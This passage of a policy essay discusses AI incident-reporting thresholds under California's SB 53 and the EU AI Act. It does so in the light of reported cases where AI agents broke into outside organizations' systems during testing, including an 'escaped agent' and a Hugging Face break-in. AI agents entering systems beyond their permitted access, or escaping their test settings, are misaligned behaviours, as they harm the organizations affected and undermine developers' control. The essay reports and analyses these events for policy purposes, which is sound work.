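These results suggest that a scheme centred on outsiders can still miss their financial losses. SB 53 is the clearest case. It addresses harm to the public, yet the state did not require a report when models entered several organizations' systems.

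A loss can fail to qualify because of its type or its size. If California lowered its threshold to $1 million, a company whose systems an AI had wiped might qualify, but a group of shops that had lost $2 million in sales might not, because nobody had damaged or taken their property. If the EU added serious financial loss to its list, lost sales would be covered, but regulators could still decide that one shop's lost sales over a summer were not serious.

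Some schemes centred on outsiders, such as the OECD's monitor and CSET's framework, include financial loss, but an entry in either places no obligation on the company. Hacking laws can make the company pay for purely financial loss, but they would not help the bookshop, because the chatbot never entered its computers.

### The case for high thresholds

Defenders of a high threshold can argue that an emergency office should mainly receive reports of emergencies. Suppose California lowered its threshold and received 5,000 reports a year. If each took two hours to assess, the office would need five or six full-time staff for this work alone, and a serious warning might wait behind hundreds of trivial ones. With a threshold based on deaths or very large losses, a company also doesn't have to decide during an incident whether a few stolen passwords are serious enough to report.

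A low threshold might also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to break-ins. If every such discovery led to an investigation, another company might prefer not to check. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that a reporting duty triggered only by a risk assessment rewards companies for assessing less carefully, unless the law sets minimum requirements for the assessment.

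They still favour a lower threshold, because a government will hear about a billion-dollar disaster without a special report. Reports are more useful if they reveal an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard before anyone is badly hurt. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) similarly sees SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and says California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

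State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but has now asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The workload argument is strong against long, urgent reports but not against short ones. If staff could assess a brief notice in ten minutes, 5,000 notices would take less than half of one person's working year. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report less serious events periodically, in aggregated, anonymous form, while the narrow categories in today's laws could apply to more demanding disclosures.

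The arguments for a high reporting threshold don't justify keeping victims uninformed. SB 53 reports go to the state, so even a much lower threshold would not by itself have told the victims in Anthropic's case about the break-ins. Lawmakers could require companies to notify an organization whenever their AI has entered its systems, whatever the loss. This would add almost no work for the authorities, and the organization could change its passwords before anyone else used them.

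### The European Commission's planned investigations

The Commission may act without having received a serious-incident report. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission asked about security, outside evaluation, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and whether the break-ins had affected organizations based in the EU.

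The investigations would concern developers' duty to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models. The Commission does not have to show that anyone died or lost property to find a breach of this duty, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work, and that it would be a stretch to say a developer had put an escaped agent into service. An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Act does not cover testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus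 escaping from a laboratory.

The text of the exemption partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents were acting on real systems. But the Act uses that phrase for trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory to gather data, and neither company intended to run such a trial.

The exemption also ends once a model is on the market. Euronews reported that the tests took place before that point. But OpenAI contrasts one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, with "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was already available. If so, the Commission would have a simpler argument for at least part of the Hugging Face case.

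Stanciuc also mentions that the Commission could treat the break-ins as evidence that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission would then have less need to prove that the break-ins affected the EU market, but it would have to persuade a court that the duty to assess risks applies to research that the Act otherwise exempts. Even if it succeeded, a fine would not compensate Anthropic's victims or Hugging Face.
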